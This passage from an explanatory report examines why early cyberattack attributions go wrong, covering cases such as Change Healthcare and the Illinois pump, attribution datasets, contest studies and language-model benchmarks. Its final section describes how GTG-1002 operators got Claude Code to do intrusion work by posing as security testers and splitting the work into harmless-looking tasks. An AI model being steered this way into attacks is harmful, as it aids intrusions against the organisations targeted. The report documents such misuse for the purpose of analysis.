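On 3 March that person, an affiliate using the name Notchy, wrote on a Russian-language criminal forum that Change Healthcare had paid the ransom and BlackCat had kept all of it. Two days earlier, a cryptocurrency address that researchers had already connected to BlackCat had received about $22 million. Notchy added that it still had the four terabytes of stolen data. BlackCat's representative replied that the gang was closing down and blamed "the feds". The gang's website displayed an FBI seizure notice, but several researchers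 thought somebody had copied it from a genuine one that the FBI had posted in December. Fabian Wosar of the security firm Emsisoft concluded that the gang's leaders were disappearing with their affiliates' money.

A dispute over commission is good evidence that the intruder wanted money, but weaker evidence of who the intruder was. Menlo Security, an American security company, reported that some of its sources in direct contact with Notchy thought a link to Chinese state hackers was highly probable, but warned that nobody had validated this. Even if Notchy had such a link, the attack could still have been for private profit, as the RA World extortion probably was. UnitedHealth, which had more of the evidence than Menlo, had by then dropped the idea that a state was responsible.

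#### What the company could have known

Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the intruders got in on 12 February by using stolen login details on a portal that let staff use their desktops remotely. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. He said the intruders then moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways", copied data, and deployed the ransomware nine days after they first entered (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

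UnitedHealth did not know the entry point on 21 February, but according to Witty, ransomware encrypted Change's systems that morning. The company did not mention ransomware in its filing a day later. States sometimes use ransomware as a disguise, as the GRU did with NotPetya, but it is far more often the work of criminals.

BlackCat was also a fairly obvious suspect. US officials had counted more than 1,000 victims of the gang by September 2023. After the FBI disrupted it that December, the gang announced that affiliates were free to attack hospitals and other healthcare providers. This suggests that "cybercriminals" was a better guess than a state, unless UnitedHealth had strong evidence that it never published, though it doesn't prove that an analyst should have named BlackCat on 22 February. UnitedHealth did not explain in its filings why it had suspected a state, and neither did Witty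 in his written testimony.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011, Illinois officials blamed a burnt-out pump at the Curran-Gardner water district in Springfield on a cyberattack that had not happened. On 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which collects reports of possible threats, reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken in and made the control system switch on and off until the pump failed, according to SC Media's *Illinois water pump failure not a cyberattack*. Somebody then leaked the report to the press.

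ICS-CERT, the federal response team for industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November. It obtained a log file but found nothing in it to support the claim. A week later, 13 days after the original report, the team announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion.

The pump had worn out. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system, had logged in from Russia to check on it while on holiday there. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," he said, as quoted in Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren’t Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011).

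The state's analysts knew of a broken pump and a foreign login, and assumed that the login explained the breakage. People were unusually ready to believe this because the discovery of Stuxnet the year before had, as The Christian Science Monitor noted, greatly increased concern about attacks on industrial equipment. In 2025, the staff of the smaller Polish heat plant made the opposite mistake and took real sabotage for a contractor's error. In both cases, the people who made the first judgement chose the explanation they expected.

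Investigators can still suspect a foreign government within days of a problem at a water system. In July 2026, malicious activity affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and that same week American authorities were investigating whether Iranian hackers were responsible, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). They had better reason to suspect an attack than the Illinois analysts did, since 30 water systems are unlikely to fail together by chance. But the large number of victims is little evidence of whether the attacker works for Iran.

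### Why a state is an attractive first suspect

A victim looks less careless if the intruder worked for a state. This matters more when the victim's security was weak, as at Change Healthcare, where only a password protected an important portal.

There is no evidence that UnitedHealth thought this way. A company that lies in a securities filing risks serious legal trouble, and UnitedHealth dropped the claim before it could have helped much. Blaming a state can also be expensive, as some of NotPetya's victims found when their insurers refused to pay.

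A more innocent explanation is that responders plan for the worst. Toby Gouker of First Health Advisory, a health-security consultancy, told SC Media that ransomware cases all look alike at first and that confirming BlackCat's role could take weeks. Until they know who the intruder is, defenders have to work from an assumption. Preparing for a spy wastes time and money if the intruder is a teenager, as when the Pentagon put staff on 24-hour shifts in 1998 to deal with the two Californians. But defenders who assume the intruder is a teenager may clean only a few machines and leave a spy in the rest.

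The second mistake is usually worse, so it can make sense to act as if a state is responsible while believing that it probably isn't. Responders who think there is a 10% chance that a state is responsible might reasonably rebuild every server. Hamre was likewise right to tell Clinton about the possible link to Iraq if there was a fair chance that the intrusions were connected with the coming air strikes.

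But a precaution can be mistaken for a finding when somebody writes it down for outsiders. The Department of Homeland Security later complained that "raw, unconfirmed data" in the Illinois case had reached the press as a Russian attack. UnitedHealth's filing may have a similar origin. If the security team told the lawyers that they were treating the intruder as a possible state actor, the lawyers could naturally have written "suspected nation-state associated". Saying that the company did not yet know who was responsible would have given investors just as much true information.

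### Whether sophistication was ever good evidence

People often assume that an attack was sophisticated because it did great damage or hit an important target, as they did in the following three cases. The Change Healthcare attack disrupted pharmacies nationwide, but it began with a stolen password. The Dyn attackers used a variant of a program whose source code was on a criminal forum. Hamre called Solar Sunrise "the most organized and systematic attack to date" on American military systems, yet the intruders relied on a well-known flaw for which a patch had been available for months, as The Register (2000) noted.

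The JPMorgan and Bachosens cases are harder because both hackers were skilled. Skill is some evidence of a state, since intelligence services can train people and give them time, but there are many more criminals than state hackers. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 serious intrusions.

| Intruder | Looks highly skilled | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 40 | 10 | 50 |
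| Criminals and individuals | 95 | 855 | 950 |

In this example, 80% of states' intrusions look highly skilled, compared with 10% of everyone else's, yet states account for only 40 of the 135 intrusions that look highly skilled, or about 30%. If better tools, including AI models, raised the criminals' rate from 10% to 20%, the states' share would fall to about 17%. An analyst who works only on espionage against foreign ministries would start with very different totals, and might be right to suspect a state before seeing any sign of skill.

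The skill an attack required can be more useful for ruling out a suspect than for identifying the attacker. The TV5Monde attack was harder than anything CyberCaliphate had done before, which was evidence against that group, but the difficulty could not show whether the real attacker was the GRU or a very good criminal gang. A crude attack does not rule out a state either, because government hackers also use stolen passwords when those are enough.

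Stuxnet is probably the best case for the old inference that a skilled attack must come from a state. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and after years of work they had nothing they could sell. Their skill was weaker evidence of a state than the fact that only a government was likely to pay for the result. Investigators can ask early on whether anyone could have made money from an attack, but they can easily answer too quickly. In August 2014 the JPMorgan theft seemed to have no commercial purpose, because people were looking for drained accounts and had not thought of stock fraud.

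## How often early attributions are wrong

Nobody knows how often early attributions are wrong. Measuring the error rate would require a full list of attributions of a given kind, recorded when they were made, and later evidence showing who was really responsible. The later evidence would have to be independent of the original evidence, since two firms can agree because one copied the other. No published dataset appears to meet these conditions.

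Two sources on attribution errors help little in estimating how common the errors are. In the talk *A Brief History of Attribution Mistakes*, Jones (2019), an analyst at the security firm FireEye, listed common ones, such as treating a scan as an attack or overestimating how unusual a piece of malware is. The talk gave no counts, and one of its stated aims was to avoid naming and shaming anyone. In *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, Gomez (2019) gave participants short invented scenarios and found that mental shortcuts and motivated reasoning played a large part in their attributions.

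### What the incident datasets record

The most detailed public record is the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project. It covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 and has a separate file of attributions. Under the coding rules in EuRepoC (2023), researchers record when each attribution became public, who made it, on what basis, and whether a security firm or a government spoke first. The rules include a code for "contested attribution" but none for an attribution that turned out to be wrong.

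Counting contested attributions would be a poor way to estimate how often early attributions are wrong. Many people contested the attribution of the Sony Pictures attack to North Korea, which has held up well. For months, few people publicly challenged the claim that a collective of young hackers had shut down Jaguar Land Rover, but that claim may be false.

EuRepoC warns that its data on an incident may change as new information emerges, and it keeps dated copies of earlier versions of its dataset. Somebody could in principle measure how often attributions change by comparing these copies and counting the incidents whose recorded attacker is different. The count would include corrections of EuRepoC's own mistakes, and it would miss wrong attributions that nobody has noticed.

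EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* also reports that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, that some take 50 months or longer, and that the average time is falling. It counts from when the attacker first gets in, not from when the victim notices. If spies enter a network in January 2024 and the victim finds them in December 2025, an attribution made the next day counts as taking almost two years. The figures also include hackers' claims of their own attacks, which often come at once. Part of the fall in the average may not be real, because an incident that began last year cannot yet have an attribution that took 50 months.

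The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a list of cyber operations that states are suspected of sponsoring. Its editors say they will announce any change in the suspected sponsor of an attack. Eleven of their update posts, covering periods between late 2017 and mid-2024, list 42 edits to older entries. None of the edits replaces one suspected state with another. Most add an alias for a hacking group or note a new accusation or criminal charge. For example, in *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, Segal and Grigsby updated the WannaCry entry to say that Japan and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had blamed North Korea.

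The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* would look much the same whether or not attributions to states were nearly always right. Its editors update it quarterly, so an attribution that lasts six days, like UnitedHealth's, can disappear before anyone enters it. State attacks that everybody wrongly blames on criminals never get onto the list. The *Tracker* acknowledges that some states posing as other groups probably "have yet to be unmasked", and gives TV5Monde as an example of a state operation that first looked like terrorism.

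Other collections have the same weakness. According to the University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026), the researchers take attributions directly from their sources without independently validating them. An edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* that covers 2012 to 2024 lists 44 campaigns that the US government has attributed to actors working for states. The list shows whom the government has accused, but it cannot show how many of the accusations are true, because it includes campaigns based on the government's own judgement.

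### Why revisions do not give the error rate

Suppose that somebody did count revisions properly, and found that 30 of 1,000 attributions had later changed. It would be tempting to conclude that 3% were wrong. But some wrong attributions never change, and a few correct ones change by mistake. Let e be the share of attributions that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that somebody later finds and corrects, and f the share of correct ones that somebody wrongly changes. The share of attributions revised, r, is then

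r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Solving for the error rate gives

e = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose that r, the share of attributions that are later revised, is 3%, as above, and that f, the share of correct attributions that investigators wrongly change, is 0.5%. All the values in this example are invented. If investigators find 30% of the errors, then e, the share of attributions that were wrong at first, is 2.5 ÷ 29.5, or about 8%. Of the 1,000 attributions, about 85 were wrong, and investigators corrected 25 of those and wrongly changed 5 correct ones. If they find only 10% of the errors, e is 2.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 26%. About 263 attributions were wrong, and investigators corrected 26 of those and wrongly changed 4 correct ones. Both cases produce 30 revisions, so a researcher, who can observe only r, cannot tell them apart.

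| Share of errors found (d) | Share of attributions wrong (e) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 56% |

Nobody knows d, and it surely varies between attacks. It should be higher for attacks like Ryuk, where outsiders had the program, than for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. Errors also take time to surface, so last year's attributions will show fewer revisions than those from 2015 even if they are no more accurate.

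Correct attributions probably change at a low but nonzero rate, f. For example, if the hackers' collective did attack Jaguar Land Rover, the later reports blaming other Russian hackers replaced a correct attribution with a wrong one.

The formula also makes it hard to compare attributors. A security firm that often corrects itself may be careless or unusually good at checking its old work. None of the Council on Foreign Relations' 42 edits changed the state named, which is likewise consistent with a low e, a low d or both.

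A better method would start with the attackers' own records. When police seize a gang's records or somebody leaks the files of a state hacking unit, researchers could list the intrusions mentioned there and look up whom people blamed for each one in its first week. This would catch errors that nobody had noticed. But the result would apply only to attackers whose records came out, and those attackers may be easier to identify than most.

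### A hacking contest with known attackers

Some researchers have avoided the problem by using contests. DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, holds an annual game of capture the flag. Each team runs a server with the same deliberately flawed programs and tries to fix the flaws on its own machine while using them to steal digital "flags" from the other teams. The organisers record all the traffic, so they know which team launched each attack.

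In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues used the 2013 recordings, which contain about 10 million attacks by 20 teams. They described each attack by how often particular bytes and processor instructions appeared in the code the attacker sent. For each team under attack, they trained standard machine-learning programs on the first 90% of the attacks and tested how often the programs identified the attacking team in the remaining 10%. Random guessing among the 19 possible attackers would be right about 5% of the time. The best program, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 37% of the time.

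Most of the errors came from copied code. A team hit by an attack could capture the code and use it against another team within minutes. In just under 35% of the distinct attacks, more than one team had sent the same code to the same target. The researchers call this deception, although a team may copy an attack simply because it works, without trying to frame anyone. Such copying is more like the Ryuk case, in which the criminals had bought somebody else's program, than like Olympic Destroyer.

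Nunes and colleagues then tried to reduce the confusion by removing some of the copies from the training data. Accuracy fell to 34% when they kept only the attacks by the team that had used a piece of code first, and rose to 42% when they kept those by the three teams that had used it most. So in this contest, knowing who had used a piece of code first was a worse guide to who would use it next than knowing who had used it most.

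*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up on the same data, added a step before the classifier. It used logical rules to weigh arguments for and against each team and eliminate the unlikely ones. The rules drew on evidence such as who had used the code before and how quickly each team usually copied others. The random forest then chose from the remaining teams.

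| Method | Correct team named |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% |
| Random forest alone | 37% |
| First set of rules, then random forest | 50% |
| Final set of rules, then random forest | 62% |

The first set of rules cut the 19 suspects to about six, but those six included the real attacker only 66% of the time. The final set kept two or three more suspects than the set before it and included the real attacker 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, the classifier could not have been right, because the rules had already removed the real attacker. Analysis of competing hypotheses also fails when the right answer is not among the hypotheses, but here researchers could measure how often that happened.

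About a fifth of the test attacks used code that had not appeared in the training data, and with the first set of rules the program got more than 80% of those wrong. This result is probably the most relevant to early attribution, because an analyst in the first week of a real investigation may also have code that nobody has seen before.

These percentages do not measure how often human investigators are wrong. The programs had only code and timing to work with, whereas a real investigator can study motives, question people and ask a hosting company for records. Real groups also do not usually copy one another within minutes. In other ways the contest was much easier than a real investigation. There were only 19 suspects, all known in advance, and the programs were trained on hundreds of thousands of attacks labelled with the correct culprit. Real investigators have to learn from past attributions,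 some of which may be wrong.

### A simulation that reached no conclusion

Analysts often hope that an attacker who is hard to identify from one intrusion will become recognisable over several. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) tested this with simulated data. It modelled eight state hacking groups on published profiles, and each group carried out 12 campaigns over 18 months. In every campaign, the hackers stole bait files containing hidden trackers. When somebody opened a file, its tracker sent back details such as the time zone, the tools on the machine and whether the connection was disguised.

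ARCANE combined these reports into a profile for each campaign, compared it with earlier campaigns and updated the probability that each group was responsible. It identified the right group 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 43.2% for a simpler method that matched each campaign to the groups' average profiles. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, which suggests that ARCANE's extra steps did not help. Waiting until there were more past campaigns to compare did not improve the results either.

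The groups were too similar to tell apart reliably. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two campaigns by the same group scored 0.85 on average, and two by different groups scored 0.80. Weinberg attributes this to skilled hackers all taking similar precautions. Accuracy hardly changed when the simulated hackers tried harder to hide.

But the correct attributions are known only because Weinberg simulated the intrusions, choosing both the groups' habits and the 24 features that ARCANE compared. If real groups differ more than the simulated ones, or differ in ways that the trackers would not detect, a real investigator could do better. The groups' profiles also come from published reports, so any wrong attributions in those reports carry over into the simulation.

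ARCANE's low confidence is perhaps its most useful result. Its confidence stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.20 from month to month, and it needed 0.85 for a high-confidence attribution, so it never made one. An analyst who followed that rule would have named nobody and made no mistakes. With the same evidence, an analyst who always published the leading suspect would have been wrong about 70% of the time. The error rate therefore depends partly on how much evidence an attributor requires before naming a suspect, so a base rate that combined cautious and hasty attributors would not describe either group.

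### Benchmarks built from published reports

Several research groups report much higher scores on real intrusions. In *Cyber Threat Hunting*, Kanwal, Noor and colleagues (2025) trained software on published threat reports, and it named the attackers with 95.35% accuracy. In such tests, the "correct" answer is the name that a security firm or another analyst gave earlier, so this score doesn't show that the software gets only one attribution in 20 wrong.

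Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, tested language models on attribution using 2,229 reports from security firms. They put 2,199 into a searchable library and kept back 30 that had appeared after the models' training data ended, so the answers would not be in that data. GPT-4o extracted the attackers' techniques, tools, servers, victims and dates from each of the 30 reports. The system searched the library for similar cases, and a language model then named the two most likely groups and their countries. Web search was switched off.

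| Model | Group: first choice | Group: first two | Country: first choice | Country: first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.33% | 73.33% | 86.67% | 93.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.33% | 66.67% | 83.33% | 100% |

These scores are far better than chance, since the models had more than 150 known groups to choose from. But 63.33% is 19 reports out of 30, and with so few reports the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 45% and 80%. Rani and Shukla also gave each model three attempts and counted a success if any of them contained the right answer. An analyst with a real case would not know which attempt to believe. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

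A higher score would still measure agreement with the report. Suppose a firm wrongly blames group X because the attackers used one of X's old tools. The library contains many reports linking that tool to X, so the system also names X, and the test marks this correct. A system that noticed the mistake would lose a point. For example, in January 2019, a program trained on the first news stories about Ryuk could have scored perfectly by blaming North Korea.

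The questions may contain hints, because whoever wrote a report had usually decided on a culprit and described the evidence that supported that decision. In one of Rani and Shukla's examples, the system correctly named APT36, a group linked to Pakistan, for a campaign against Indian targets. Its reasons included a tool called Crimson RAT and web addresses with Indian themes, which are well-known signs of that group. Investigators seldom have such well-sorted evidence in the first days of an investigation.

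Even a small share of errors in a benchmark's answer key makes a score hard to interpret. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the published attributions are wrong and that a system agrees with 95% of them. If the system repeats all the published mistakes, it is right about the real culprit 85% of the time. If it disagrees only where the published attribution is wrong, and finds the real culprit each time, it is right 95% of the time. The benchmark cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because that would require knowing the error rate of the published attributions, which nobody knows.

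Such tests can still measure something useful. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models write profiles of the attackers described in 412 articles for *CyberThreat-Eval*, a benchmark based on the work of Microsoft's analysts. Human experts then judged the profiles for accuracy, clarity and use of sources. A model that writes good profiles could save an analyst hours of reading. But each task starts with a published article, so it tests how well a model explains an existing attribution, which may itself be wrong.

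### Sony Pictures and other attributions that held

Correct early attributions attract less attention than wrong ones, so a history of attribution mistakes can give the impression that early attributions usually fail. People have also criticized some correct early attributions as strongly as the wrong ones.

On 24 November 2014, staff at Sony Pictures found threats on their screens from a group calling itself Guardians of Peace. The attackers erased computers and published unreleased films and private emails. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. On 19 December, 25 days after staff found the threats, the FBI blamed the North Korean government.

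The FBI said that the file-deleting program resembled earlier North Korean malware, that it contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean ones, and that the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. Critics could reasonably object to all three points. Hackers share code and servers, and the resemblance to the 2013 attack implicated North Korea only if that attack had been attributed correctly. The attackers had also asked for money first and mentioned the film only later. Some critics suspected an insider, and the security firm Norse pointed to a former employee.

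Digital Guardian's *The Deadly Game of Cyber Mis-Attribution*, written soon afterwards, used Sony as an example of how much room for error there is when analysts have little intelligence from human sources to help them connect technical traces to real people. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and had connected from addresses used only by North Korea, another claim that outsiders could not check.

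Better evidence about the Sony hack became public in 2018, in the US complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer also charged over WannaCry. The complaint linked the hack, through shared email accounts, to the people who spread WannaCry and robbed Bangladesh's central bank. A disgruntled Sony employee would have had no obvious reason to share accounts with them. Segal and Grigsby added the complaint to the Council on Foreign Relations' entries for all three operations without having to change the suspected state in any of them.

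The complaint is not fully independent confirmation. An FBI agent wrote it, and no court has tested it, because Park has not stood trial. But it contains specific claims about accounts and dates that are hard to reconcile with the insider theory. The attribution to North Korea is very probably correct, but the critics were right that the evidence published in December 2014 was thin. Readers who had only that evidence had good reason to be less certain than the FBI.

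CrowdStrike's attribution of the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee was also doubted at first but has held up. The company blamed two Russian groups in June 2016. The next day, someone calling themselves Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone, and many people doubted CrowdStrike, partly because the committee was paying it. Two years later, US prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers and said they had invented Guccifer 2.0. Mandiant's identification of Unit 61398 and Ukraine's immediate accusation of Russia over NotPetya have held up too.

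These cases show that a quick attribution can survive years of scrutiny. Neither they nor the failures show how often early attributions are wrong, because people remember both kinds of case for the arguments about them. The great majority of attributions are probably neither seriously challenged nor later confirmed.

### The revised cases

The table lists cases in which the first explanation later changed or lost support. Each delay starts at the first claim. Where a case has two delays, the shorter one ends at the first public sign of the new explanation.

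| Case | First claim | Revised claim | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Perhaps Iraq | Teenagers in California and Israel | About three weeks |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | An intruder using a Russian address | No intrusion | 13 days |
| South Korean banks, 2013 | An address in China | An address inside one of the banks | One day |
| JPMorgan, 2014 | Perhaps the Russian state | Criminals | About eight weeks |
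| TV5Monde, 2015 | CyberCaliphate | Russia's GRU | Two months; ten years for the French government |
| Bachosens, 2017 | A state | One criminal | Weeks, before publication |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Extortionists | North Korea | Three days; seven months for the White House |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Extortionists | Russia's GRU | Three days; seven and a half months for Britain and the US |
| Neuron and Nautilus, 2017 | Turla's tools | Iranian tools that Turla had taken over | Two years |
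| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea or China, among others | Russia's GRU | Two weeks; 32 months for the indictment |
| Ryuk, 2018 | North Korea | Russian-speaking criminals | About two weeks |
| WhisperGate, 2022 | Sandworm | Another GRU unit, 29155 | 32 months |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | A suspected state | The BlackCat gang and an affiliate | Six days |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters | Other Russian hackers, according to unnamed sources | Almost ten months |
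| Polish power grid, 2025 | Sandworm | The FSB's Centre 16 | One week; almost six months for governments |

The table can't be used to calculate an error rate because it includes only cases whose attribution changed. A rate would also require the number of comparable attributions that did not change, which nobody has. Any estimate would therefore depend on how many unchanged cases someone chose to add. Adding Sony, the Democratic National Committee and Unit 61398 would give an error rate of 15 in 18, while adding 300 routine cases instead would give about 5%.

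The rows also record different kinds of claims. The first claim about Change Healthcare was a company's statement to a regulator, while Symantec's analysts suspected a state in the Bachosens case only among themselves. American officials never formally accused Iraq. Counting only formal attributions by governments or security firms would leave perhaps half of the rows, while counting every published suspicion would add the Dyn outage and many newspaper stories.

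For the same reason, the table cannot show whether people more often blame states for criminals' intrusions or criminals for states' intrusions. A gang wants to be paid, so it has reason to claim responsibility, as BlackCat did, whereas a state that has been mistaken for a gang has good reason to keep quiet. Cases in which criminals were wrongly blamed for a state's intrusion are therefore probably harder to find, and the table may contain too few of them.

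The delays in the table also understate how long errors typically last, by an unknown amount, because they cover only errors that somebody has found. A wrong attribution from 2016 that still stands, for example, has no delay to report.

### Level, attributor and elapsed time

Early attributions seem more reliable about the country than about the organisation within it, as in the Polish and WhisperGate cases. Rani and Shukla's models were also better at identifying countries than groups. In one example, their system output Kimsuky instead of Lazarus, the group named in the report, but both groups are North Korean.

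This advantage exists partly because there are fewer countries than groups. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77% of all suspected state operations since 2005. An analyst who knows that a state is responsible and guesses among those four will often be right with hardly any evidence. The 77% is based on attributions, so it is too high if analysts suspect those four too readily. The advantage disappears when the question is whether any state was involved, as it was at JPMorgan and Change Healthcare.

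Findings about machines are the easiest to check. The South Korean regulator's mistake, for example, lasted only a day. Claims that a government ordered an attack are the hardest to check, and evidence that would settle them may not appear for years.

There is no sound basis for ranking governments, security firms and victims by accuracy. Governments have more sources and often wait months before naming a culprit, so they can be expected to be wrong less often. None of the cases in the table is a formal accusation against a foreign state that a government later withdrew, which is mildly encouraging. But governments' errors are also less likely to come out, because a retraction would be embarrassing after imposing sanctions and outsiders can seldom check secret evidence. Agreement from other countries could help confirm an attribution if they had investigated separately, but EuRepoC finds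 that most attributions come from a single state.

Security firms' mistakes are more visible because rivals examine the same programs, which makes the firms look less reliable than governments even if they are not. Victims make few detailed attributions, and UnitedHealth's error is one case. Attackers' claims about themselves deserve separate treatment because they may be lies. The GRU invented both CyberCaliphate and Guccifer 2.0, while BlackCat's claim was true.

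A stated confidence level should help readers judge an attribution, but few attributions include one. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2021) describes a standard under which high confidence means that investigators see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative, which is stricter than the usual American definitions. Nobody can yet test whether high-confidence attributions hold up better than others, but researchers could do so after ten years if officials published a level with every attribution and used the levels consistently.

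The same investigator should usually be more accurate about the same intrusion after six months than after six days, but nobody knows by how much. Comparing early attributions with late ones would not measure the improvement, because investigators attribute easy cases sooner than hard ones. Late attributions could be wrong more often even if waiting had improved every one of them. In a fair test, investigators would write down a probability for each suspect after a day, a week, a month and a year, then keep all four answers to check against any better evidence that appeared later.

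The revised cases give only a rough idea of how much waiting can help. Waiting two more weeks would have avoided the errors about the South Korean address, the Illinois pump and Change Healthcare, because the evidence that corrected them was already in someone's records. It would have helped little with WhisperGate.

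## AI developers as sources of attributions

AI developers now hold some of the records that could correct an early attribution. An attacker who uses a commercial AI model leaves the company that runs it with a record of their prompts, account details, payments and hours of activity. AI developers have begun to publish attributions based on these records.

### What a provider can see

Suppose Anton, the freelancer in the Danish case, had used an AI model to steal from the wind-turbine firm. The firm's logs would contain a supplier's password and the address of a server in Rotterdam. The model's provider might have Anton's instructions to copy the blade designs and ignore the payroll, his list of manufacturers to try next, and the card he paid with. It could have all this on Saturday, before anyone in Denmark noticed the theft. But it would learn about the broker only if Anton mentioned him.

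Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published several cases based on such evidence. It labels the attackers GTG, for "generative threat group". Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. The group's AI agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. A provider can use files like these to link attacks whose victims know nothing of one another, so it is well placed to recognise a threat cluster.

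Attackers may also tell the model what they want. A Russian-speaking thief who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days said the goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. The victims could only have guessed this from what the thief tried to open.

An attacker's own words can be false. The people behind GTG-1002, a campaign that Anthropic found in 2025, told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude's replies were also unreliable, sometimes listing passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. A model's report of a successful theft is therefore weak evidence that one happened until somebody checks with the supposed victim.

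The evidence an AI developer holds can be enough to identify individuals. Anthropic identified two members of GTG-10007 as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic did not explain how it learned this, but people often use one account for both work and personal tasks, so a developer may see a job application alongside an attack.

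Anthropic was less definite about whom the students worked for. It called their work espionage and said the material they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it did not claim that a government had hired them. It also reported that they limited their hands-on intrusions to victims inside China, which is odd for a team gathering foreign intelligence. The company apparently knew who carried out the intrusions but could not say who else, if anyone, was responsible.

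### What a provider cannot see

A provider cannot look inside the victim's network, and it has no intercepted messages. It sees only part of the operation if the attacker switches between models, and none of it if the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on a private server.

The account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Programs access an AI model with an API key, which identifies the paying customer. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, had stolen such a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If Anton had stolen the Danish firm's key, the provider's records would at first have made it look as though the Danish firm was attacking its competitors.

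Resold access creates a similar problem. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and used its answers as training data, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story published by Internazionale. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that one of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance footage of a tracked person. An analyst who looked only at the Claude account would have attributed the surveillance to an AI company.

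Anthropic has also seen users hide behind foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that mask their internet address. So a provider may know exactly what somebody typed without knowing who or where they were.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and notifying affected organisations. On 13 November it set out its findings in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

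The attackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The attackers disguised their purpose by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

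In the report, Anthropic states as fact that the attackers were "a Chinese state-sponsored group". In its announcement of the same name, it says it holds this view with high confidence. It does not give its reasons in either document.

Some of the published details suggest espionage. The attackers chose targets that would interest an intelligence service, and they seem to have handed their access to other teams afterwards. But none of this points to China in particular. The tools don't either, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that anyone can download. Anthropic may have had much better evidence, such as payment records or the language of the prompts, but if so, it didn't publish it.

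Security researchers objected to this almost at once. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *Anthropicが中国の国家支援ハッカーがClaude Codeで自律的なサイバー攻撃を行ったと発表し技術的な証拠を示さず批判された*, a Japanese summary of an article in the security publication BleepingComputer, reports their complaints that Anthropic had published no indicators, prompts or logs and had not explained the grounds for its attribution. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

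The critics were asking for both technical indicators and the grounds for the attribution. Indicators such as server addresses would have let other organisations check whether the same attackers had targeted them, and let other firms compare the servers with those of known Chinese groups. But they might not have shown who the attackers were. To judge that, readers needed the grounds for the attribution, which Anthropic could have described in general terms without publishing anyone's prompts. It had shared information with the authorities and some affected organisations, so a few outsiders may have been able to check part of its account, but everyone else had to trust the company.

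Anthropic made one correction, the day after publication. It changed its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The error did not bear on who was responsible, but it was large and concerned records that only Anthropic could see.

Anthropic does not appear to have published indicators or its reasons since. Its September 2026 report mentions the campaign mainly as a forerunner of later attacks and calls it "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", without naming China. This is weaker than the 2025 wording, and may be a deliberate retreat or just the cautious phrase that the later report uses for several groups. The Japanese site still listed the matter as unresolved when it last updated its entry in November 2026. The original attribution has not been publicly confirmed, but nobody seems to have published a rival one.

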